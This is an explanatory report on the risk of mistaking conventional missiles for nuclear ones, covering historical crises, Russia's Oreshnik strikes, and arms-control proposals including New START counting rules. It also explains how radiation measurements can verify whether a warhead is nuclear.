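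The opposite error, a false positive, occurs when one side moves conventional weapons and the other mistakes this for preparations for a nuclear attack. The second side might back down, which Acton calls inadvertent deterrence, but he thinks it is more likely to respond with nuclear preparations of its own. The first side did not expect its move to be misread, so it has probably taken no precautions, such as explaining the move or keeping the weapons away from sensitive targets. It would see its opponent bringing nuclear weapons into a purely conventional war for no apparent reason.

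A mistake can also mislead a government about what its opponent can do. In the best-known example, a hypothetical war between the United States and China, American commanders would want to destroy the conventional missiles that threaten their ships and bases. If some of those missiles turned out to be nuclear, Beijing might take the strikes for the start of a campaign against its whole nuclear force. It could then fit warheads to its remaining missiles, threaten nuclear use or, at worst, launch a limited nuclear strike, despite its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

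Mistaking a conventional warhead for a nuclear one can also lead to escalation, though Acton considers this less significant. If NATO mistook some of Russia's conventional cruise missiles for nuclear ones, it might ignore them because it thought nuclear use very unlikely, and then suffer heavy losses when Russia fired them. Those losses would increase the pressure on NATO to widen the war.

### Cuba, Egypt and Korea

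American analysts drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion about the cruise missiles in Cuba. U-2 aircraft photographed conventional coastal-defence missiles at four sites, and the analysts identified them correctly. The nuclear version was still in crates and had a nearly identical airframe, so the analysts assumed that the crated missiles were conventional too, but about eighty nuclear warheads had come with them.

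Meanwhile the American military was planning an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that large air strikes were "almost certain to lead to an invasion", and nobody in Washington knew that Soviet troops had nuclear-armed cruise missiles to use against it. The mistake may have mattered less than this suggests, because President Kennedy and his advisers probably knew about another nuclear weapon on the island, the short-range Luna rocket, and so would have expected an invasion force to face nuclear fire. But the cruise missiles could also have hit American ships at sea and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which Acton argues would have made a nuclear exchange harder to confine to Cuba. The crisis ended before the effect of the mistake could be tested, but it shows that a false negative can persist even under the closest attention a government can give.

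The same crisis shows how leaders can mistake conventional weapons for nuclear ones. On its first day, McNamara argued that if there were nuclear warheads for the Soviet missiles, "you must assume" there were warheads for the aircraft too, including the MiG-21 fighters. He knew he had no direct evidence, and he was wrong about the MiG-21s. Kennedy, who would have given any order to strike, disagreed. He could not see why the Soviets would let a nuclear war begin so clumsily, and thought the fighters probably carried conventional bombs. So the tendency to assume the worst is strong, but not every leader shares it.

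The 1973 case came closer to the chain of events that worries Acton. On 24 October, in the last days of the Yom Kippur War between Israel and a coalition of Arab states, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, partly to warn Moscow against sending troops to Egypt. American instruments had also registered radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, the *Mezhdurechensk*. On 26 October the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. By 30 October it said only that this was possible. Tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation where there was none, and no evidence of a shipment has emerged from Moscow since. The Soviet Union may have answered the American alert with a preliminary order to part of its missile forces.

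This is the strongest historical case because a false positive seems to have helped cause a real nuclear alert, though the Soviet troops alone might have been reason enough for it. The doubt also concerned a ship's cargo and a faulty detector, and no dual-capable missile or aircraft was involved. The case is good evidence that governments can act on false positives, but weaker evidence about dual-capable weapons as a cause of them.

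The evidence from Korea is weaker because it comes from a state news agency that had good reason to exaggerate the threat. The agency called one of the B-1B flights a "surprise nuclear strike drill". If the generals in Pyongyang believed this, they mistook a purely conventional show of resolve for a nuclear threat.

### Oreshnik

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one had a conventional payload. It is a ballistic missile without a glider, so its landing point is easier to predict than a glide weapon's, but it is just as hard for an observer to tell what it carries.

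The launch came two days after President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine, which his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described as a "certain signal" to the West. But Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre automatically notified its American counterpart 30 minutes before the launch, Peskov said in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. He added that no agreement obliged Russia to do this for an intermediate-range missile. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice "briefly before the launch". American officials already expected such a launch and had briefed Ukraine and other allies in the days before, according to Semafor's *Russia informed US of incoming ballistic missile attack on Ukraine*.

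Ukraine was less sure what had hit it. Its government first announced that Russia had fired an intercontinental missile, then had the debris tested to identify the weapon and its warhead, SpaceWar reported. The White House said it had seen no sign of Russia preparing to use a nuclear weapon and had no reason to adjust the US nuclear posture, the Kyiv Independent reported in *White House sees no indication of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons*. American officials were judging the missile by what the rest of Russia's nuclear forces were doing, which is about the only evidence available when a sensor cannot identify the warhead.

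Russia fired a second Oreshnik on the night of 8 January 2026, at the Lviv region in western Ukraine. It landed less than 70 kilometres from NATO territory, and Latvia called an emergency session of the UN Security Council (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *EU officials left scrambling in wake of US silence*, 2026). The missile apparently carried dummy warheads, which the conflict monitor ACLED interprets as a signal to the West (*Ukraine war situation update*, 2026). The US embassy in Kyiv had warned of a major air attack beforehand, which Pavel Podvig took as a sign that Moscow was notifying Washington of Oreshnik launches (Meduza, *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in suspected Oreshnik ballistic missile strike*, 2026). But Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms-control researcher in Moscow, said it was still unclear whether Russia had given notice (The War Zone, *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic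 Missile Used In Large Scale Attack*).

A third strike hit Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. Russia reportedly launched two missiles that night, and the other may have landed in territory its own troops occupy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fourth "Oreshnik" on Ukraine may have struck its own troops*. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's top diplomat, accused Moscow of "reckless nuclear-brinkmanship", DW reported. None of the three strikes carried a nuclear payload, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia fires Oreshnik hypersonic missile at Ukraine* (2026) noted.

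These strikes are a poor test of the danger after launch. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have launched a nuclear response to a conventional missile it mistook for a nuclear one. The United States could have, but it was not the target, and at least the first time it knew half an hour ahead that a missile was coming. The strikes do suggest that a short warning through an existing channel is worth having, even between governments on very bad terms. But a state that wanted to surprise its enemy with a conventional glider would have a strong reason not to send one.

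### When a state wants the doubt

Kallas also called the May strike a "political scare-tactic". If she is right, Russia chose the missile partly because people associate it with nuclear weapons, so the ambiguity is deliberate and Russia would see no reason to remove it.

Uncertainty over whether a weapon is nuclear predates hypersonic gliders. In July 1948, three weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe and described them to the press as "atomic-capable". B-29s could be modified to carry atomic bombs, but these had not been. If Soviet leaders had worked that out, they could have taken the threat for a bluff.

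China may use uncertainty differently, to protect its conventional missiles. American commanders might hesitate to attack them if they could not be sure of sparing the nuclear ones. Experiments suggest that people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know, and Acton thinks this tendency might hold an American president back. Chinese experts generally deny that Beijing mixes its forces for this purpose, and its practice of keeping nuclear and conventional brigades apart supports their denial. Two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, say that Beijing never set out to entangle the two forces, but has found the result "potentially useful" and is now reluctant to separate them.

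Acton accepts that China could benefit from American doubt about which warhead a missile carries. To maintain that doubt in a war, however, China might have to deploy its nuclear missiles alongside its conventional ones, and earlier than it otherwise would. China couldn't control how American analysts interpreted this deployment, and they could see it as preparation for nuclear war.

### What the record can prove

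The sceptics' simplest argument is that no mistake about a warhead has ever led to nuclear use. This is true, and it counts against anyone who thinks that such mistakes usually end in disaster. It says much less about smaller risks. Suppose that there have been twenty crises since 1945 in which a mistake of this kind could have led to nuclear use, and that each carried a 5% chance of it. (Both numbers are guesses, for illustration.) The chance of getting through all of them would be

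0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

So a world that ran this risk would have a clean record more than a third of the time. Even if the chance in each crisis were 14%, which few governments would knowingly accept, the record would stay clean about one time in twenty.

The record cannot prove Acton's case either. He admits that the likelihood of escalation is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate. He cites past nuclear alerts as evidence that one side's alert provokes another's, but most of them began with real nuclear moves, and all of them stopped short of nuclear use. He reasons that a government that has made a false positive does not know it, and would presumably react as it would to a real nuclear move. That is a fair inference, but the 1973 alert is his only example of a false positive that seems to have set off a chain of alerts. He bases his claim that the danger is greater before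 launch than after it on the length of time, the range of options and the number of countries involved, and nobody has a count of incidents that could test it.

Any such count would also be incomplete, because governments do not always find out that they were wrong. The United States planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing about the nuclear cruise missiles there. It learned of them only some thirty years later, after the Soviet Union collapsed, when former Soviet officials told their American counterparts.

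## What arms-control measures have been proposed, and what became of them?

Analysts who worry about warhead ambiguity have looked for ways to prevent mistakes rather than discover them thirty years later. Some measures would help observers know which weapons are nuclear. Others would limit the number of glide weapons, or the number of countries that own them, which does not require knowing what the weapons carry.

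In February 2019 the United Nations published *Hypersonic Weapons* (Borrie, Dowler and Podvig, 2019), a survey of the options. It drew on a closed meeting of officials and independent experts in Geneva the previous November, where several participants said that many governments knew little or nothing about gliders. None of the three expert panels on missiles that the UN General Assembly had set up since 2000 had discussed the subject. Later in 2019 diplomats, military advisers and independent experts spent a day working through a scenario, described in the *Hypersonic Weapons Table Top Exercise Report* (2019) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. No negotiation followed. Governments have not adopted any of the main proposals in full, although New START, the lapsed US-Russian treaty, already contained parts of several.

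### Banning ambiguous intercontinental missiles

In 2020 Acton urged the United States to propose that it, Russia and China agree not to acquire ambiguous missiles of intercontinental range, whether ballistic, cruise or gliding. He counts a missile as ambiguous if it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, or if it looks like another missile that carries the other kind. Under such an agreement, an observer who could identify the type of an intercontinental missile would also know which kind of warhead it carried.

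He singled out intercontinental missiles because he thinks the danger of escalation probably grows with range, and because no nuclear-armed state seemed to have an ambiguous one yet, so such weapons would be easier to give up. The main obstacle to building one was achieving the accuracy that a conventional warhead needs, and he did not expect that obstacle to last much longer.

Acton expects Russia, China and the United States to keep their long-range ballistic missiles nuclear under the ban. Russia would probably arm its intercontinental gliders with nuclear warheads and China might do the same, while the United States would probably want conventional ones. He thinks each side might accept this imbalance. Russia developed gliders largely to get nuclear warheads past American defences, so it might forgo conventional versions if the United States accepted limits too. The United States is already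 vulnerable to a Russian or Chinese nuclear attack, so it would lose little by allowing their nuclear gliders and would gain by stopping conventional ones.

Acton himself raised the main objection to his proposal. Russia and China are probably more interested than the United States in eventually fielding ambiguous intercontinental missiles, so they might see the ban as an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. China has the stronger reason to refuse, because it has fewer ways than Russia to hit the United States with conventional weapons. Acton suggested pairing the ban with something the two countries wanted, and left it to them to say what.

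No government has taken up Acton's idea of keeping dual-capable intercontinental missiles out of every arsenal, and it may soon be too late. New START defined intercontinental missiles as those with a range over 5,500 kilometres, and the reported range of China's DF-27 is 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. If the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is right that the DF-27 is dual-capable, China may already have such a missile.

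### Declaring what each type carries

Acton also wanted the three governments to declare, publicly or in private, whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or dual-capable, and to update the list when they modify a weapon or acquire a new one. This would settle disputes like the one over the DF-17 if other governments believed the declaration. For a missile with interchangeable warheads, the declaration would only confirm that it can carry nuclear or conventional ones.

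A government could lie, and even an honest declaration may fail to convince. Russian officials and experts have worried that American gliders will turn out to be dual-capable, although Washington has repeatedly said they will be conventional. Acton proposes combining declarations with talks in which officials can question one another, though he thinks declarations would have some value even alone. In *Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (Acton, 2013), he had gone further and suggested inspections to show that American long-range conventional weapons were not nuclear.

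In practice governments make such statements separately and when it suits them. The United States describes its gliders mostly in budget documents written for Congress, and Acton doubts that Moscow and Beijing have much confidence in those descriptions. Governments can already report their missiles to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but few do. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig counted 36 countries that reported anything for 2017, of which 13 listed the missiles they held. The register's missile category also combines nuclear and conventional missiles.

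### Separate bases and visible differences

If nuclear and conventional weapons looked different or were deployed in different places, satellite images could be used to distinguish them before launch. In 2013 Acton recommended deploying long-range conventional weapons away from nuclear ones and putting them on boosters never used for nuclear weapons. In 2020 he made a more modest proposal, that officials privately point out differences that already exist. For example, Russia and China could explain whether their nuclear mobile missiles travel with different support vehicles from their conventional ones.

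New START (2010) required heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons to be distinguishable from non-nuclear bombers of the same type. The two kinds could not share an air base unless both governments agreed. Each side had to show the other the first bomber of each type that it converted to non-nuclear use, and the treaty stopped covering a type once none of its bombers were equipped for nuclear weapons. The American B-1B was removed from the count this way.

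This worked because a bomber is large, is kept at a known air base and can be inspected on the ground. But it reassured only the other party to the treaty. North Korea was not a party, and it denounced the 2017 B-1B flights as nuclear drills.

Mobile missiles are a harder case because they survive by hiding. If American analysts learned which Chinese launchers carried nuclear warheads, they could use the information to hunt those launchers, or to avoid attacking them by accident during a conventional war, which is the danger Acton fears most. Beijing would have to judge which use was more likely. Acton accepts that this discussion might be possible only alongside arms control that made Russia and China less afraid for their nuclear forces.

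The United States has followed part of the advice by giving Dark Eagle its own booster. But the Navy's version will go on submarines, and Acton warned in 2013 that weapons at sea would share deployment areas with nuclear ones and would be very hard to inspect.

### Notice of launches and tests

States could also reassure observers by announcing launches in advance, so that the observers' satellites detect an expected launch at the stated time and place. Acton listed launch notices among his measures in 2013, and Borrie, Dowler and Podvig proposed that states formally exchange information on glider flights, including tests. However, a notice does not prove what the missile carries, and a government planning a nuclear attack could send a false one.

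Governments have gone further with notification than with any other measure. New START required the United States and Russia to exchange regular notices through their nuclear risk reduction centres. If either side realised that its own actions might look ambiguous, Article VIII required it to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, such as telling the other beforehand that it was raising the readiness of its forces.

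By 2019, 139 states had subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which they report launches of ballistic missiles. A glider is launched on a ballistic booster, so Borrie, Dowler and Podvig think the code applies to glider launches. They think some states have probably announced glider tests under it, even though the members have never explicitly discussed gliders. China does not subscribe to the code and did not take part in the exchanges between Washington and Moscow.

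Launch notification has survived the worst disputes between the United States and Russia. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of long-range ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It also used the same kind of channel to give warning before the first Oreshnik strike. These notices are useful, but they mostly cover tests and launches meant as signals, not surprise attacks.

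### A ban on flight tests

The American physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 2015 for a ban on testing hypersonic missiles. Few governments would rely on a glider that had never flown, so an early enough ban would have kept gliders out of service, and there would have been no need to determine whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Compliance would also have been fairly easy to check, because early-warning satellites detect the launch of the large rocket that a glider needs.

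Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar who has written about Beijing's mixed missile forces, objected that space planes would be a loophole. A space plane is a reusable craft that returns from orbit by gliding through the atmosphere at hypersonic speed. A state could go on testing much the same heat shields and steering and call the work a space programme. China's round-the-world glider test of 2021 bore out his objection. When newspapers reported it, the foreign ministry replied that China had tested a reusable spacecraft. The rocket launch would be equally visible for a weapon test or a space-plane flight, so negotiators would have had to agree on which flights counted as weapon tests.

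Borrie, Dowler and Podvig also warned in 2019 that a proposed test ban might make the several states close to fielding gliders hurry to finish their tests first. Nobody negotiated a ban, and the tests continued. A ban today would make it harder for newcomers such as South Korea to develop gliders, but it would do less about weapons already in service. Russia, for example, has kept Avangard on duty since 2019, though its last known flight test was in 2018.

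### Export controls

Richard Speier, George Nacouzi and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed a plan to keep gliders from spreading beyond the United States, Russia and China, the three countries that then had them. Under the plan, summarised in *Hindering the spread of a new class of weapon* (World Economic Forum, 2017), the three would first agree not to export complete hypersonic missiles or their major parts. Governments would then decide case by case on exports of items that also have civilian uses, such as engines, fuels, design and modelling tools, navigation equipment and testing facilities. *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (RAND, 2017) presented this cooperation as possible despite the three countries' differences.

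Export controls would limit how many governments could cause doubt about whether a glider carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and how many pairs of neighbours would have to worry about it. They would not help identify the warhead on a Russian, Chinese or American glider.

The obvious forum was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of 35 states that restrict missile exports. Its strictest rules cover missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. But Borrie, Dowler and Podvig point out that the regime's definition of payload leaves out whatever keeps the weapon flying. A glider that destroys its target by impact therefore counts as part of the vehicle, and the payload may be almost nothing. Dark Eagle's warhead is far lighter than 500 kilograms, so a weapon like it would probably fall under the looser rules despite its long range.

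SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, was still urging the members to clear up the ambiguity over gliders. The United States, Russia and China never made the joint promise that RAND wanted. South Korea's successful test in October 2026 also shows that export controls slow a country with a strong aerospace industry but do not stop it from building its own glider.

### Counting gliders whatever they carry

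A treaty can also count every long-range missile against the same ceiling, whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. This limits the number of missiles and removes the advantage of calling a nuclear missile conventional, though it does not reveal what a particular missile carries. In 2013 Acton called this a potentially powerful way to reduce the risk, and wanted any future US-Russian treaty to count all long-range conventional weapons of this kind.

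New START already counted conventional warheads on ballistic missiles the same way as nuclear ones. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The warhead limit refers to "nuclear warheads" on bombers but only to "warheads" on missiles, where it counts re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Inspectors therefore counted every re-entry vehicle on a missile, whatever was inside it.

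If the United States had put four conventional warheads on each of 24 Trident missiles, the missiles would have used about 3% of the 700 places allowed for missiles and bombers, and the 96 warheads about 6% of the 1,550 allowed for warheads. The Pentagon could accept this because it planned only a few such weapons. Miller, a senior defence official, told senators in 2010 that they would be a "niche capability" and that the United States could keep a strong nuclear force even if they counted towards the limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic, Yes, Non-Ballistic, No*.

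He also said that the United States would not count gliders, and his case rested on a definition. New START covered ballistic missiles, which it defined as having a "ballistic trajectory over most of" their flight. A glider leaves that trajectory early. The results were uneven:

| Weapon | Counted under New START? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trident missile with conventional warheads | Yes | It is a ballistic missile, and re-entry vehicles count whatever they hold |
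| Avangard on an SS-19 missile | Yes | The SS-19, as the RS-18, is on the treaty's list of existing missiles |
| US Navy glider on a submarine | No, on the American reading | It glides for most of its flight |
| Dark Eagle | No | Its range is below 5,500 kilometres, and it glides |
| B-1B bomber after conversion | No | No nuclear-equipped B-1B remained |

Russia's nuclear glider, Avangard, counted toward the New START limits because of the old missile that carried it. Russia accepted this and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, the month before it declared the weapon operational. Twelve Avangards counted as twelve missiles and twelve warheads. The same missiles with six ordinary warheads each would have counted as 72 warheads.

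A glider on a completely new booster would have been treated differently. If either side believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, Article V let it raise the question in the treaty's standing commission. The two governments would then discuss the weapon, but they did not have to agree or stop building it in the meantime.

When the US Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, it tried to settle in advance whether the treaty would limit American gliders. Its resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), stated the American understanding that future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range would not be "new kinds" if they did not otherwise meet the treaty's definitions. The resolution specifically protected research on gliders, which it described as weapons "capable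 of boosted aerodynamic flight". Any limit on them would require an amendment to the treaty and the Senate's consent, even if the two governments had agreed on it in the treaty's commission.

That left nuclear gliders open to challenge as a new kind of arm, but conventional ones exempt, so the answer would depend on a warhead that nobody outside could see. In 2010 this suited the United States, which was developing conventional gliders. By May 2019 American officials were complaining to senators that Russia was building new strategic weapons that the treaty would not count, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) recorded. (Russia's new weapons also included a nuclear-powered cruise missile.)

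Russia's position was also unclear. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig noted that Moscow, too, said weapons without ballistic trajectories should stay outside the limits, but seemed open to discussing the question. When they wrote, neither side had shown any willingness to raise it formally. They expected each country to field only about a dozen intercontinental gliders, too few to upset the balance between the two.

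Proposals for a successor to New START have kept the idea. Acton and Vaddi also propose rules for long-range gliders on aircraft that New START did not count, such as Russia's Tu-22M bomber and the converted B-1B. But there is no treaty that could include any of these rules.

### Trading gliders for missile defences

Russia says that it built Avangard because the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2019 the scholar Heather Williams considered a trade in which one side would limit its gliders and the other its missile defences. Arms controllers usually trade like for like, such as warheads for warheads. Trading limits on different weapons could suit countries with different worries, and it would address Russia's stated reason for wanting gliders. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig thought that a wider agreement, covering missile defences among other weapons,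 might be more realistic than one on gliders alone.

The main obstacle is that Washington does not accept that its defences threaten Russia. It has long said that they exist to stop a few missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, and an American president who limited them would be accused of leaving the country exposed to those countries for the sake of a deal with Moscow. The trade would also do nothing about American gliders, because the United States wants them for fast conventional strikes, not to get nuclear warheads past defences.

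New START included a small part of the bargain. Its preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and the parties promised not to put interceptors in missile silos or submarine tubes, except in silos already converted. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate then declared that the preamble had no legal force, that any further limit on defences would need Senate consent, and that such limits were "not in the national security interest".

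The prospects have worsened since. President Trump wants a much larger shield, Golden Dome, which the Congressional Budget Office has estimated could cost $831 billion over 20 years, according to Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026). Officials in Moscow fear that it would neutralise Russia's nuclear forces. When one state builds gliders, its rivals also have more reason to build defences, and vice versa. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig noted that American advocates were already citing Russian and Chinese gliders to argue for tracking satellites, and expected Russia to respond to such satellites with more gliders or other weapons.

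### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years. This ended its limits and its rules for counting conventional warheads on strategic missiles, counting Avangard, and separating nuclear from non-nuclear bombers. It also ended the standing commission where either side could have raised the question of new gliders. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reported that the treaty had also provided for 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year.

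Much of this had already stopped. The two governments suspended inspections during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the ceilings, and the United States then withheld its own data. According to *The End of New START*, published by NTI (an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers), American officials found no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits. But for three years running they reported that they could not confirm the number of Russian warheads without inspections.

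That supports Pavel Podvig's view, which he gave to Meduza, that the treaty was valuable more for its inspections, data exchanges and notifications than for its limits. By his measure, most of that value was lost three years before the treaty expired.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did too, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, then told the *New York Times* in January that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would get a better agreement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes the offer as turned down, but the association's *New START at a Glance* records only that Washington never replied.

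On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

### Technical and political causes

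The difficulty of telling whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead only partly explains why governments did not adopt these measures for gliders. It is a serious obstacle to declarations and to a ban on missiles that could carry either kind, because both rely on statements that other governments cannot check in flight. But test bans, export rules and ceilings on the number of missiles can be enforced without identifying warheads, and governments did not adopt those for gliders either. In 2010 the Senate had a working method for counting missiles regardless of their warheads, but it kept American gliders out of the count because it wanted the United States to remain free to build them.

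Negotiators would also have had to distinguish gliders from space planes, define payload and find a way to inspect submarines. These are hard drafting problems, but the parties to New START solved comparable ones for bombers and missile canisters when both wanted a treaty.

The political causes look stronger, and missile defence is the main one for Russia and probably for China. As long as the United States rejects limits on its missile defences, Russia can argue it needs weapons that evade them.

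China is hard to include in a treaty with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon puts China's whole stockpile in the low 600s, according to NTI, while New START alone allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A common ceiling at that level would let China more than double its forces. A ceiling at China's level would require the other two to cut by more than half, and unequal ceilings would require China to formally accept permanent inferiority. China declined to join talks in 2020 and held one round with the Biden administration in 2023, with no further rounds. Because the Trump administration insists on including China, the disparity now also holds up an agreement with Russia.

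Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads are valuable to the armed forces that own them, and this may be the hardest cause to remove. A country that wants to deliver both kinds over the same distance can develop one missile instead of two, and Acton calls the savings dramatic. Some governments may also want their enemies to be unsure which kind a missile carries. The United States has kept its gliders conventional, but it has defended its freedom to deploy them without limits.

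Acton adds psychological and bureaucratic reasons. Nobody can put a price on a small chance of nuclear war, so it carries little weight in decisions about what to buy. The danger is also invisible in peacetime, while Chinese missile tests make the news. Officials who want to reduce it seldom have powerful allies. The one clear exception he could name in the United States was Congress's refusal to pay for conventional warheads on Trident missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, funding cuts at the State Department and the nuclear security agencies have also left fewer officials to negotiate a successor to New START.

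## Can inspectors tell the warheads apart on the ground?

A neutron detector is too far from a warhead in flight to identify it, but inspectors on the ground can get close. The plutonium warhead that Fetter and colleagues modelled would send one neutron through a square metre 100 kilometres away every 3.6 days. At one metre, the rate is about 32,000 neutrons per square metre every second, against a natural background of about 50. Portable equipment can detect that within seconds or minutes, provided the missile's owner lets inspectors get that close.

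### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Soviet Union first agreed to such measurements under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which had three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres.

The SS-25's first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The treaty allowed this resemblance as long as the two stages were not interchangeable. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. American negotiators feared that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 might contain an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Soviet negotiators eventually agreed to let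 inspectors measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall.

The inspectors first needed reference readings for each missile type. In the summer of 1989 an American team took them at one base for each type. The two governments set out the method in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each. Each canister lay horizontally above a grid of up to 81 measuring points half a metre apart, with 16 more along its top and one side. The teams took two readings at every point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30%. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, to confirm that the right missile was inside.

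Three warheads give higher readings than one, and in a different pattern. Suppose that each warhead emits 400,000 neutrons a second and that the detector is 1.5 metres below the missile's centre line. A single warhead on that line sends

400,000 ÷ (4π × 1.5²) ≈ 14,000

neutrons per square metre past the detector every second. Now put three such warheads in a ring, each half a metre from the centre line, with one at the bottom. The lowest is 1 metre from the detector and the other two are about 1.8 metres away, so the rate is

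(400,000 ÷ 4π) × (1/1² + 2/1.8²) ≈ 51,000.

That is about 3.6 times as many. The readings across the grid also form a wider, less regular peak. (This ignores the missile's own materials and assumes that both types carried identical warheads, so the real ratio was probably different.)

In later inspections the Americans could choose up to 14 of the points. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25's, the missile passed; otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at each base to have opened regardless of its readings. This was useful because an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed the neutron test. If one of nine canisters held such a missile, each inspection had one chance in nine of finding it.

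The method worked for telling one nuclear missile from another. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, it was the only part of the INF Treaty's verification that dealt with the missiles' nuclear components. Checking a conventional glider would be simpler, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the neutron count was no higher than background.

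### Proving that an object is not nuclear

New START inspections addressed that simpler question. Sandia had designed the American detectors for the INF Treaty, and the two governments later approved the same equipment for New START. Sandia Lab News wrote that "the purpose was different but the measurements were the same". Inspectors have since used a newer model in Russia, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

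Inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles on a missile as bumps under a cover, as Morić and Korda (2025) explain in *Inspections without Inspectors*. The inspectors did not measure the warheads. The detectors were for objects the host declared non-nuclear, such as decoys, and the treaty gave the host the right to use the detectors to back up its declaration.

The host's escorts usually moved the object at least 50 metres away from the warheads, or put shields between them. The inspectors chose a point on the object, and an escort placed the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from it. The escort also measured the background at least 50 metres from the missile. Both figures were averages of two readings. If the average background count was B, the object passed when its own count was no higher than

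B + 4√B.

With a background of 400 counts, the limit was 480. Radioactive counts vary at random by about the square root of their size. When inspectors average two readings of the background and two of the object, the difference between the averages also varies by about √B, where B is the background count. That is 20 counts here, so the limit is four standard deviations above the background. An object that added nothing to the background would exceed it about once in 30,000 tests. Inspectors recorded any count above the limit, but such a count did not formally establish that the object was nuclear.

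A neutron detector would easily pick up the plutonium warhead in Fetter's study. At 2 metres, the warhead's neutrons would outnumber the background by about 160 to one, and hiding them would take several tens of centimetres of plastic or similar shielding, which would hardly fit inside a glider. The detector might miss the uranium warhead, which emits hardly any neutrons. Inspectors could check for uranium by aiming neutrons at the object from an outside source, which makes uranium atoms split and release more neutrons.

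The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried out a similar check in March 2023, when it ran a mock inspection with the Swiss armed forces at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. The exercise was based on an imaginary agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage at bases with nuclear-capable missiles or aircraft (UNIDIR, 2023). Inspectors had to confirm that the items still in storage were non-nuclear, and some of their measurements used external radiation sources.

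The same approach should work for Dark Eagle if its warhead is conventional, as the Army says. A detector held against the glider's nose should then register only background radiation. Foreign inspectors would not have to see inside the glider, and a cover could hide its exact shape and heat shield. The United States could invite observers to measure a few gliders without a treaty. This would be an example of the "demonstrative verification" that UNIDIR (2025) recommends, in which a state proves its compliance on its own initiative. However, Russian inspectors complained about the hard covers that the United States placed over the re-entry vehicles on Trident missiles, because they suspected that a missile might carry more than the permitted eight.

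### What a full reading reveals

Proving that a warhead is real is harder, because a thorough measurement reveals how it works. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a detector that records them can show whether a warhead contains plutonium or uranium and how pure the material is. Casing materials absorb low-energy gamma rays more than high-energy ones, so the proportions that get through also reveal something about the layers around the core. Neutrons that arrive in bursts help show how much plutonium there is, and an X-ray image would show the dimensions.

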